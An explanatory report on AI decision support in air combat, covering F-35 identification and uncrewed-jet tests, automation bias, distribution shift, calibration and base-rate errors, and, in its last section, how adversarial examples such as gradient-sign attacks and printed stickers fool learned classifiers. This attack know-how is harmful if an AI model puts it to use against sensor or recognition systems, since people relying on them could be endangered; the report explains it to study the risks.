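# Over-reliance on AI decision support in air combat: how learned systems fail, how they are deceived, and whether people catch the errors

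## What does AI do in air combat today?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in air combat is software that identifies aircraft and radars from sensor readings, recommends actions to a crew, or flies an uncrewed jet under human supervision. Radar processors, autopilots and guided missiles have depended on automation for decades. Learned systems are newer, and engineers fit their behaviour to data or simulated experience instead of writing explicit rules.

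By the end of 2026, Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 fighter, had flown a learned model that put its own identifications on the pilot's display. The US Air Force had ordered two types of uncrewed combat jet into production while several companies were still competing to supply the software that will fly them. In both programmes a person still decides whether to fire. How much protection that decision gives depends on how often the software is wrong and how often the person notices.

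### One engagement beyond visual range

Pilots now usually fight aircraft that are too far away to see, so they must use sensors to tell friend from foe, according to Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026). Suppose two fighters are on patrol while an air battle manager, an officer aboard a surveillance aircraft or at a ground station, watches a wider area and directs them by radio and data link.

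The first step is to detect an approaching aircraft. The fighter's radar sends out pulses, and software separates aircraft echoes from ground echoes and noise. Other receivers pick up the approaching aircraft's radar and radio emissions. The pilot chooses where the radar searches, but the air battle manager, who has a larger radar, often sees the aircraft earlier.

Software then joins successive detections into a track, the record that a combat system keeps of one object's position, speed and assigned identity. It also merges reports from several sensors and aircraft, so that each object should have only one track. When aircraft fly close together or cross paths, the software may attach one aircraft's identity to another. Pilots and the air battle manager compare their pictures of the airspace by voice to catch these errors.

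The third step is combat identification, which means deciding whether the track is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. One source of evidence is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken, switched off or set to an old code, and an airliner cannot answer the encrypted military query at all. The pilot and the air battle manager therefore also consider other evidence, such as flight plans and the track's origin, height, speed and type of radar. Even the radar type is indirect evidence, because countries on opposite sides may fly the same exported model.

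Next, someone has to decide whether to declare the track hostile. Rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a crew may shoot, determine whether the pilot may do this alone or must wait for the air battle manager. Software helps by calculating whether a missile would reach the target. There is little time, because two jets closing at a combined 600 metres per second cover 60 kilometres in 100 seconds.

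After the pilot fires, a radar-guided missile such as the American AIM-120 flies towards the point where it is predicted to meet the target, receives corrections from the launching aircraft, and switches on its own small radar for the last stretch. No step in that sequence rechecks the target's identity. The pilot and the air battle manager then assess the result from their sensors, but a vanished track may mean that the aircraft was destroyed or that it dived below radar cover.

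### Showing, recommending and acting

Software can enter this sequence in three roles, and the person's part in an error differs in each.

In the first role, AI shows the pilot a fused picture, a single display that combines all the sensors. Army Recognition's *U.S. Tests AI Integration on F-35 Fighters to Enhance Targeting*, which covers the 2026 test, notes that the F-35 had this display long before anyone added a learned identification model to it. A fused picture doesn't propose actions, but a pilot who believes a wrong label on it has already been misled.

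A decision support system presents an identification, a ranking or a recommended action that a person may accept or reject. An error in its output does harm once somebody accepts it. Examples outside the cockpit include the US military's Maven Smart System, which supports targeting, and the Air Force's DASH experiments, in which software generates options for air battle managers.

In supervised action, by contrast, a person sets a task and limits, the software works out how to fly, and an error takes effect unless the person steps in. A test pilot of uncrewed combat jets, writing in War on the Rocks, described the job as changing from pilot to "something like a dog handler". Learned software has also flown close-range dogfights, in the AlphaDogfight simulations and on the X-62A, a modified F-16, but the uncrewed jets now entering production are the main case of supervised action that an air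 force intends to field in large numbers.

### Rules, training and confidence scores

In rule-based automation, a programmer writes the rules. For example, a rule might label a track neutral if it follows a civil air route at airliner speed and sends a civil code. The rule may be bad, but an engineer can read it, see which condition produced the label, and change it.

A learned system learns from examples instead of using such a list. To build one that recognises radars, engineers gather recordings of radar signals and label each with the correct name. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels. The engineers hold back some recordings as test data, to check that the model also works on signals it did not train on.

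A good test score is evidence that a system can handle signals like those in the collection, but much weaker evidence that it can handle a radar operating in an unfamiliar mode in wartime. The unfamiliar mode is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data in use. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) lists such shifts and the scarcity of combat data among the main limits of military decision support systems. The scarcity is worse in air combat because, as Semafor points out, unfriendly countries hide what their aircraft can do.

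Most learned classifiers also give each possible answer a numerical confidence score. Calibration is how closely these scores match how often the system is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 identifications scored at 90 per cent are correct. However, a model trained to recognise ten types of radar commonly divides its confidence among those ten, so it gives an eleventh type one of the ten names, sometimes with a high score, unless the engineers have provided for the answer "unknown".

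### The F-35 identification test

On 23 February 2026, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that it had flown a learned combat identification model in an F-35 at Nellis Air Force Base, Nevada, under the name Project Overwatch. The company claimed this was the first time a tactical AI model had generated an independent identification on a pilot's display in flight. It also said the model "resolved ID ambiguities among emitters" and shortened the pilot's decision time.

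Emitters are sources of radio signals, including radars, communication systems and air defence systems (The Aviationist, *F-35 Tested with AI-Enhanced Combat Identification Capability*, 2026). In the site's reading, the model could help pilots recognise threats missing from the aircraft's existing database. Identifying a radar is only one part of combat identification, because someone must still work out who is operating it to tell friend from foe.

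After the flight, engineers used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model "within minutes" and loaded the new version for the next flight. If this works as Lockheed Martin claims, it shortens the time during which the model cannot identify a new signal. It also shifts some of the risk to the labelling, because a model trained on a wrong label will repeat the mistake on every later flight. What a pilot has learned about where the previous version was unreliable may also no longer apply to the new one.

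Lockheed Martin's announcement included no accuracy figures, such as an error rate, the number of emitters, or a comparison with pilots who worked without the model. The company claims faster decisions, but without these figures readers cannot tell whether the rate of wrong decisions also changed. It described the flight as a demonstration and said the results would inform "future development and potential integration pathways". The Aviationist said it was unclear whether the model is part of the upgrades now under way on the F-35.

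### Collaborative combat aircraft

Collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters under a person's supervision. They carry extra sensors and weapons and take on risks that pilots would otherwise face, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). The US Air Force awarded these contracts in June 2026 for General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44A Fury, whose prototypes are designated YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A.

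The U.S. Air Force said in *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* that it would buy more than 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) by the end of the decade and intended to field about 1,000 in all. By September, it wanted at least 500 by 2032, Trevithick (2026) reported in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*. Price is part of the appeal. An Air Force officer put the cost of a CCA at one third of an F-35A's, or about $28 million based on a price of about $83 million for the crewed jet.

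The Air Force buys the software separately from the airframes. Six companies are in a six-year vendor pool, and three of them (Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) are competing in two six-month rounds. The Air Force is due to choose a main supplier for the first generation by summer 2027. All must build to a common government architecture so that their programs can move between aircraft. The Air Force has therefore committed to the airframes about a year before choosing the software whose decisions operators will have to supervise.

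Two flight tests announced in February 2026 are examples of how people supervise uncrewed jets. Collins Aerospace claimed that its Sidekick software had flown a YFQ-42A for four hours with a single operator on the ground (Oxford, 2026, *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program*). General Atomics announced a flight in which an F-22 pilot ordered an MQ-20, an older uncrewed jet, to manoeuvre, change waypoints, fly patrols and carry out simulated engagements (The Aviationist, 2026, *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test*).

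An F-22 pilot did the same with a YFQ-44A in October. Stassis (2026) reported in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that the pilot gave high-level directives, which the onboard software interpreted and executed. Shield AI said that this software was its Hivemind, and that three weeks later Hivemind also flew several CCAs in formation through beyond-visual-range tactics (Defense Daily, *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*). The company did not disclose how many aircraft flew in the formation, or which models, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*.

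The programme has had one serious accident. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, injuring no one. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot error about the aircraft's weight and balance. The company corrected the software and announced the return to flight on 21 May.

Live missile shots began in July. In the first, according to an Anduril account quoted in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026), the YFQ-44A took off, the company's Lattice software received a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage, and it fired an AIM-120. General Atomics' aircraft followed in November with a shot from its internal weapons bay, which Stassis (2026) reported on 1 December in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. According to Indian Defense News'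 *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026), both types were expected at an exercise called Emerald Flag later that month.

Both American missiles flew at "digital targets", which are simulated aircraft. Such a test can show that the aircraft carries out an order and that the missile leaves it safely. It gives little evidence about identification, because the testers supply the target and nobody has to distinguish it from an airliner or a friendly aircraft. Australia's air force went further in December 2025, when it used a Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat to hit a real target drone with an AIM-120 missile. But that test also took place on a range where everyone knew beforehand what the target was.

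The U.S. Air Force says in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that the decision to shoot "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the same statement, General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said that the aircraft can run the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two claims are compatible if the operator approves one particular track and the software carries out the rest of the sequence. If the parameters were wider, such as permission to engage any hostile track in an area, the operator would still formally make the decision, but the software would select which aircraft to shoot at.

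### A wrong machine and an unnoticed error

Over-reliance means depending on automated output more than its accuracy in the situation warrants. Automation bias is the tendency to follow wrong automated advice (commission errors) or to miss what the automation did not flag (omission errors). Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject correct automated advice.

The test pilot's article in War on the Rocks shows how hard it is to avoid both. On the autonomy software's first live flight in one of the CCAs, the aircraft had to hold a height and speed inside a marked area. It made an inappropriate turn, and the pilot overrode it to avoid the risk of a collision. He had an expert on call and a heading planned in advance, neither of which a combat pilot can count on.

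He worries more that operators will reject good behaviour because they do not understand it. He had reviewed the Air Force's draft manuals for these aircraft and found no guidance on judging whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken". This is one pilot's testimony about early software, and in his own example the machine was plainly wrong. But an operator who sees only the turn cannot be sure whether the agent has made a mistake.

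An AI system can be wrong, and the person using it can fail to notice. These two failures need to be measured separately, as an example with invented numbers shows. If software identifies 100 tracks and gets 10 wrong, an operator who accepts everything passes on 10 errors. A second operator, who visibly exercises judgement, catches 6 of the 10 but also overturns 9 of the 90 correct identifications, and so passes on 13 errors.

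An analyst cannot tell how often errors will go uncaught from the software's test score or the presence of an operator. The analyst also cannot simply multiply the software's error rate by the operator's rate of missing errors, because the same conditions can raise both. An unfamiliar radar or a jammed data link makes the software more likely to err and also removes other evidence the operator would have used to check it.

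## Why do learned systems fail in conditions they were not trained on?

Training adjusts a model to match the labels in its examples, and many features of those examples can help it do so. Some are features of the object itself, but others come from the place, the season or the equipment that produced the recordings, and these stop predicting the label when the system is used in a different setting.

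Suppose engineers record one radar at a desert range and another at sea. Reflections off sand and water would distinguish the two sets of recordings as well as the radar pulses do, and nothing in the training procedure favors the pulses. The model may still score well on recordings held back for testing, because these come from the same two places. If the desert radar is later used at sea, the model may mistake it for the other one.

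Let x be a sensor reading and y the correct identification. The training examples come from a distribution P(x, y), the mixture of readings and identities that the engineers collected. Combat examples come from a different distribution, Q(x, y). Training lowers the average error under P, and a test on held-back examples estimates that same error. The error under Q may be very different. The two distributions can differ in the readings (fog, a new sensor, an unusual viewing angle), in the mix of identities (more hostile aircraft in wartime), or in what a reading implies (a country that flies an exported radar changes sides).

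A medical example shows how large the loss can be. *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for distribution shift, includes small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and software must decide whether each image contains a tumour. The version described in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) has 302,436 training images from three hospitals and 85,054 test images from another. *Ready, Fire, Aim* (Browne, Harp and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell from about 93 per cent to about 70 per cent at the new hospital, and attributes the fall to differences in lighting, patients and photography. Half of the images show a tumour, so guessing would score 50 per cent, and the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Engineers call this brittleness, a sharp loss of performance after a change that a competent person would handle.

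### Radar images with the vehicle cut out

A recent experiment measured how much a military-style recogniser depends on the wrong features. It used synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines the echoes an aircraft collects along its path into a picture of the ground. Researchers have long tested SAR recognition on MSTAR, a public collection of images of ten military vehicles from the 1990s. Networks now score about 99 per cent on it, but most of its public images come from a single location (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025, *ATRNet-STAR*).

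Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicle in every MSTAR image, then trained and tested a network on the remaining frame of ground, which was 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

Liu and colleagues built a collection to replace MSTAR, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Shaya's network could often identify the vehicle from the background in this collection too. It scored 63.3 per cent with the vehicle removed, against 2.5 per cent for guessing. The collection's standard test divides the images at random, so near-identical views of one vehicle can appear in both the training set and the test set, which probably raises the scores further.

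To test for distribution shift, Shaya used a version of the collection that divides the images by scene. Shaya trained the network on vehicles on sandstone or bare soil, then tested whether it could recognise vehicles in factory, urban and woodland scenes.

| What the network saw | Accuracy on held-back images from the training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
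| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The network scored 8 points higher on new scenes when the surroundings were hidden, so the background had caused some of its errors. But it explains only part of the loss, because a network given only cut-outs of the vehicles still dropped by 64 points. Those cut-outs included some ground, since they were 80 pixels wide and the vehicles typically filled about 45. A vehicle's own echo may also look different in a cluttered place.

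Pretraining on more radar images did not solve the problem. Shaya repeated the test with SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images. SARATR-X relied on the background more than the first network, which had started from ordinary photographs, and it scored 16.8 per cent on the new scenes. Shaya gives little weight to the ranking of the two, because the collection's official results put SARATR-X slightly ahead, with both models below 20 per cent.

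Viewing angle had a similar effect. Networks trained at a single depression angle (how steeply the radar looks down) scored between 83 and 89 per cent at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 per cent when it was 30 degrees away and 26 per cent when it was 45 degrees away. Adding training angles did not help, but Shaya held the number of images fixed, so each added angle left fewer images for the others. The result therefore does not show that collecting more data would not help.

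In the finding most relevant to air combat, adding images of some vehicles to the library made the network worse at recognising the others. At a 45-degree gap in viewing angle, accuracy was 22.4 per cent when the network had no images of any vehicle at the test angle. When it had such images for most vehicles, accuracy on the few without them fell to 9.0 per cent, and the network misidentified most images of those few as a vehicle in the library. An air force probably has thorough recordings of its own and allied aircraft but patchy ones of its opponent's. If the effect carries over to aircraft, adding recordings of friendly types could make the software more likely to identify an enemy aircraft as friendly.

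Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint, and its percentages do not transfer to fighters or radar emissions because they come from stationary ground vehicles. There is little reason to expect aircraft to be easier to classify, since Liu and colleagues consider them harder to classify in SAR images than vehicles or ships because their smooth surfaces produce less distinctive echoes. Public collections of these aircraft images are also small, and one covers six types of civil aircraft at three airports.

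### Why confidence can stay high

A fall in accuracy would do less harm if the system's confidence fell with it. The formal definition of calibration shows why it may not. Let c be the confidence that a system gives its chosen answer. The system is well calibrated if

P(answer is correct | confidence = c) = c, for every value of c.

To check this, engineers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

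ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and the sum runs over all the bins. Zero is a perfect score.

Calibration is measured over a population of cases, so a system can be well calibrated under P and badly calibrated under Q. Suppose a tumour detector gave every answer a confidence of 93 per cent and was right 93 per cent of the time at the old hospitals. If it still gave 93 per cent at the new hospital but was right 70 per cent of the time, its calibration error would rise from zero to 23 points, but a doctor would see no change in the scores.

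The usual way of computing confidence allows this to happen. A typical classifier calculates a raw score z for each identity it knows and converts these scores into confidences with the formula

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

If a classifier trained on three radars gives them raw scores of 6, 1 and 1, the softmax formula assigns the first a confidence of 98.7 per cent. The formula uses only the differences between the scores and does not measure how far the reading is from the training examples. An unfamiliar radar that shares one strong feature with a known type can therefore raise that type's score and be misidentified with high confidence.

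Engineers have to choose how unfamiliar a reading must be before the system labels it "unknown". They set this threshold using the unfamiliar examples they can find, which don't include the opponent's hidden radar modes.

### When most hostile labels are wrong

How much an operator should trust a hostile label also depends on the proportion of tracks that are hostile. Suppose that 2 of 100 tracks are hostile, and that a classifier flags 95 per cent of the hostile tracks and 5 per cent of the others. On average it flags 1.9 hostile tracks and 4.9 harmless ones, so only about 28 per cent of its hostile labels are right.

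The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If h is the share of tracks that are hostile, s the share of hostile tracks that the classifier flags, and f the share of harmless tracks that it flags, then

share of hostile labels that are right = hs / (hs + (1 − h)f).

Suppose a new air route brings aircraft types that the classifier has never seen, and false alarms rise from 5 to 15 per cent. Overall accuracy falls from 95 to about 85 per cent, but the share of hostile labels that are correct falls to about 11 per cent. The table also shows two other situations.

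| Situation | Hostile tracks in 100 | False-alarm rate | Hostile labels | Share of those labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test, half the tracks hostile | 50 | 5% | 50 | 95% |
| Quiet patrol | 2 | 5% | 6.8 | 28% |
| Quiet patrol after the shift | 2 | 15% | 16.6 | 11% |
| Attack, no shift | 13 | 5% | 16.7 | 74% |

The classifier looks very reliable on a test set where half the tracks are hostile. Many laboratory sets are balanced this way, including the tumour images. On a quiet patrol, where few tracks are hostile, the same classifier with the same error rates is usually wrong when it labels a track hostile. Its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.2 per cent for 90 per cent of those labels to be right.

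The last two rows show why an operator may not notice the change. In both cases, the display shows about 17 hostile labels, up from 7. The cause may be a classifier that has started to fail or an attack by 13 aircraft. The operator cannot tell which from the count alone and needs evidence that does not come from the classifier.

### Perception and scarce combat data

Browne and colleagues, four US Air Force officers writing as test pilots in the journal *Æther*, argue that combat aircraft will constantly meet unfamiliar conditions for which no peacetime programme can prepare their software. Their argument covers problems with perception and data, and they add a third problem, deliberate attacks on the software.

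Browne and colleagues begin their argument about perception with self-driving cars, which still misread ordinary roads. American investigators reported in 2020 on a fatal crash in which a Tesla's vision system did not consistently detect a lorry crossing its path, although the lorry had been visible for five seconds. A fighter has to build a picture of its surroundings across hundreds of miles, from sources that contradict one another. Its displays sometimes show friendly aircraft as enemies, or tracks where no aircraft exist. An experienced pilot can recognise that the picture makes no sense and look for more information. Browne and colleagues see no sign that current software can do this, and they argue that more aircraft with more sensors will not supply that judgement.

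The paper concludes that it is impossible to produce a complete training set for air combat in peacetime. The last two documented American air-to-air kills of crewed fighters took place in 1999 and 2017, and much of the other data is classified, unlabelled or about equipment that air forces no longer use. Large exercises such as Red Flag do not produce enough examples to fill the gap. Simulation can produce any number of examples, but only with the variables and interactions that its designers thought to include.

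That conclusion is hard to dispute, but it proves less than it is meant to. Human pilots also go to war without having seen everything, though the paper argues that instructors teach them to handle surprises. The disagreement is therefore about how well a learned system copes with conditions missing from its training. Engineers can measure this by withholding some conditions from training and then testing the system on them. Shaya's results support the view that learned systems cope poorly, at least for SAR.

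The comparison with self-driving cars is weaker than it looks. Browne and colleagues write that Waymo has yet to deploy fully autonomous vehicles successfully, but Waymo was already selling driverless rides in several American cities when their article appeared. Those cars work in mapped areas and don't face an enemy, so their success is weak evidence about combat. It does count against Browne and colleagues' description of the barriers as "closer to insurmountable". Training data is also scarcer for some tasks than for others. An air force can record infrared images of its own jets on any clear day, but it may not encounter an opponent's wartime radar mode until the war.

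### What the dogfighting agents were given

According to Browne and colleagues, the best-known successes of AI in air combat did not involve perception. Their main example is the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, a contest of simulated gun fights organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which learned agents beat an experienced F-16 pilot. They claim that the software had perfect information about its opponent's position, speed and direction, while the pilot did not.

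*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's agent, which beat a human pilot 5–0 and finished second in the tournament behind Heron Systems' agent. The simulation gave the agent its opponent's position, velocity, attitude and remaining health without any sensor noise, and the agent could act on this information 50 times a second. To damage its opponent, the agent only had to keep the other aircraft inside a narrow cone ahead of its own nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The paper's main text does not describe what the human pilot could see, so it does not show how the pilot's information compared with the agent's.

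Even inside the simulation, running the agent on a different computer could change who won. Pope and colleagues found that the same trained network gave outputs that differed by around 0.000001 on different graphics processors. These differences compounded over thousands of decisions, and the agent lost some fights it would otherwise have won. The team solved the problem by training the agent with fewer decimal places in its inputs and outputs.

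In December 2022, agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in flight tests against simulated adversaries, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). In September 2023, the X-62A flew its first mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Here too, the agents received the opponent's position. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, told the aviation site TWZ and other reporters that pods on both aircraft shared their positions and movements over a data link, and that this data was noisier than simulation data.

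Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* (2026) gives a different account. In it, Chase Kohler, the test wing's spokesman, said that human operators locked onto the targets in the earlier dogfights while the AI flew the aircraft. In both accounts, the agent did not have to find its opponent.

Colonel James Valpiani, then the commandant of the Test Pilot School, told TWZ that even with "perfect state data" the team saw many deviations from the simulation in the dogfights, a problem engineers call the sim-to-real gap. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, but that figure does not show how many of the changes were meant to close the gap.

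Official accounts of these flights may overstate how much the agents did. After Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A in May 2024, the Air Force claimed that nobody aboard had touched the controls during the entire flight. Browne and colleagues report that the agents were active only in limited portions of the test flights and could not take off, land or set up the dogfight. They say the Air Force corrected its press release after they asked about it.

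### Varied simulation and real flights

Developers try to address the data problem through domain randomisation, which means varying the simulation so widely that reality looks like one more variation. In each simulated flight, the program draws new values for conditions such as wind, aircraft weight, sensor error or the opponent's behaviour. An agent that depends on one exact value will often lose, so training favours behaviour that works across the range. Pope and colleagues listed the technique as future work, together with imperfect information about the opponent. They had already begun to randomise the starting positions to keep the agent from fitting them too closely.

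Browne and colleagues object that randomisation covers only what engineers know to vary. The objection is strong for a weapon or tactic that nobody has seen, but weaker for fuel weight, wind or sensor noise, which engineers can measure on their own aircraft and then vary.

Have Remy, a project flown in late 2025, tested whether behaviour learned in simulation carries over to a real jet. An agent on the X-62A had to evade a surface-to-air missile without help from the pilot. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports billions of simulated missions in training and more than 100 test points in flight. According to SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'*, only the best-performing agents flew on the aircraft, and pilots handed over control from a tablet and stood by to take it back.

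Lockheed Martin claims "robust sim-to-real transfer", but its account does not compare the simulated and real results. The company also says that its engineers could recreate the agent's flight behaviour in simulation, correct faults and send an update to the aircraft within hours. That would help with errors that show up in testing. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) makes clear, however, that the missile existed only as a simulated warning. The flights therefore provided evidence of how the agent handles a real aircraft, but not of whether its sensors would have found a real missile in time.

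### HAVE HEAT and its cooperative target

HAVE HEAT, a series of flights at Edwards Air Force Base in April 2026, is the best answer so far to the criticism about supplied positions. The X-62A carried Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, an infrared search-and-track sensor that detects the heat of other aircraft and emits no signals. An AI agent used this sensor to steer the X-62A towards a T-38, a crewed training jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs.

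The accounts leave some doubt about how much of the perception the agent did itself. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026), the Air Force's own account, says that agents could "ingest live infrared sensor data" and direct the aircraft to the target. Kohler also told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the AI locked onto the targets without human help. Lockheed Martin says that the X-62A with its pod tracks the T-38 and feeds data to the agent, which flies the intercept. If the pod's existing software turned the infrared picture into a track, the agent had to cope with a real track's errors and delays but did not have to recognise an aircraft in an image. This would still be a clear advance on relying on a data link from the opponent.

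Neither announcement gives the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. Even if all 27 attempts succeeded, and each was an independent trial under the same conditions, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The announcements also omit how often the sensor lost the target, the weather, and how the agent judged distance. The last omission matters because a two-dimensional image does not directly give range or closing speed, as TWZ noted after the earlier dogfights.

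A cooperative target also removes several of the hardest parts of the task. As in the live missile shots from uncrewed jets, the testers chose the target beforehand, so the flights did not test identification. Neither account mentions other traffic or any attempt by the T-38 to hide in cloud, release flares or break away. The intercepts also provide little evidence about false alarms, which determine what share of hostile labels are correct on a quiet patrol. To measure false alarms, testers would have to fly the system among many harmless aircraft and count how often it picked one of them.

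TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI 'Brain'* (2026) likewise treats engaging an uncooperative enemy as a harder, unsolved problem. Kohler told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the X-62A should have a new radar, PhantomStrike, by the end of 2026, and that more elaborate tests should follow in early 2027. Those tests would be much better evidence about distribution shift if the engineers excluded one type of aircraft and one kind of weather from the training data, as Shaya did with scenes, and published results for both familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

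## How can small, deliberate changes fool a learned sensor system?

Distribution shift happens by accident, as when a radar moves from desert to sea, but an opponent can also search for changes that make a recogniser fail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, to make a learned system give a wrong output.

Researchers have known since at least 2014 that whoever controls a model's input can manipulate its answer. But according to DARPA's *SABER*, which describes a programme to test such attacks, nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings. The danger to combat aircraft is therefore still in dispute.

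### How a thousand tiny changes add up

The sensor reading x now consists of many numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and y is still its correct label. Training lowers the model's loss L, a number that grows as the answer of the model f moves away from the correct label. The attacker does the reverse, and looks for the change d that raises the loss most while no single number moves by more than a small limit e:

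maximise L(f(x + d), y), subject to |d_i| ≤ e for every i.

This is an untargeted attack, because the attacker accepts any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a specific wrong answer, such as "friendly", and lowers the loss for that label instead.

A linear model shows why small changes can be enough. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, s = Σ w_i x_i. Suppose a positive score means "hostile" and a negative one means "friendly". To push the score up, the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by e and lowers every input that has a negative weight by e. Each change adds e|w_i| to the score, so the total shift is

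e × Σ|w_i|.

With 1,000 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and a change of e = 0.01 in each input, the score shifts by 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1.0. A track that scored −0.5 now scores +0.5, so the system labels it hostile instead of friendly.

Random noise of the same size shifts the output far less because its upward and downward pushes mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.1 and each of 1,000 inputs moves by 0.01 in a random direction, the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000, or about 0.03. The deliberate change is about 30 times as effective, so a recogniser that passes a test with noisy images may still fail against an attack too faint to see.

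Over small changes to the input, many deep networks behave enough like linear models for the same trick to work. The attacker calculates the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each input increases the loss, and moves every input one step in that direction. This is the fast gradient sign method, d = e × sign(∇L). Stronger attacks repeat the step many times. An attack is called white-box when the attacker knows the network's design and weights and can therefore calculate the gradient directly.

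### Stickers on road signs

An opponent can rarely feed data directly into an aircraft's camera, so they usually have to change the object in front of it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) did this with black and white stickers on a stop sign in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*.

A pattern that works in one photograph may fail in the next, because the distance, angle and light change and a printer cannot reproduce every colour. The team therefore looked for a single pattern d that worked on average across many photographs x_i of the sign. In slightly simplified form, they minimised

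λ‖M·d‖ + N(d) + average over i of L(f(x_i + T_i(M·d)), y*).

The mask M confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for large changes. N(d) penalises colours a printer cannot produce. T_i tilts and scales the pattern to fit each photograph. The label the attacker wants is y*, here a speed limit. The researchers shaped one of their masks like graffiti so that people would ignore it.

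The researchers tested the stickers on two classifiers, one trained on American signs and the other on German signs with American stop signs added. In the stationary test, they photographed the sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. They then filmed it with a phone while driving towards it at up to 20 miles an hour, and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of images in which an abstract sticker pattern made the classifier report the speed limit the researchers had chosen.

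| Test | American-sign classifier | German-sign classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary camera, image cropped by hand | 100% | 80% |
| Camera in a moving car | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| Crop varied at random | 70% | 60% |

The stickers worked well on the road as well as in the laboratory, but the attackers had built both classifiers and knew everything about them. They also cropped the images by hand, whereas a real vehicle must first use an object detector to find the sign in a wide scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that another group tested the stickers on the best detectors of the time and failed to fool them. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method could fool a detector.

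Browne and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that classifiers make such errors with more than 90 per cent confidence. The German-sign classifier did so in 8 of the 15 positions. The American-sign classifier's confidence in the false speed limit never exceeded 79 per cent, and it was below 40 per cent in two positions. A display showing those scores would have given an attentive person some warning.

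Range also affected how well the attack worked. The same team made a sticker that caused a standard classifier to label a microwave oven a phone. The classifier's confidence in "phone" was 78 per cent at 2 feet and 31 per cent at 20 feet, but at 15 feet it correctly identified the microwave.

### What the attacker has to know

In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the target model. A common method is to train a substitute model, find a change to the input that fools the substitute, and try that change on the target. If it also fools the target, the attack is said to transfer.

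Keeping a system's details secret protects it less than one might expect. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of photographs in ten classes. They then attacked it repeatedly with the fast gradient sign method, giving the attacker less information each time.

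| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| (No attack) | 73% |
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

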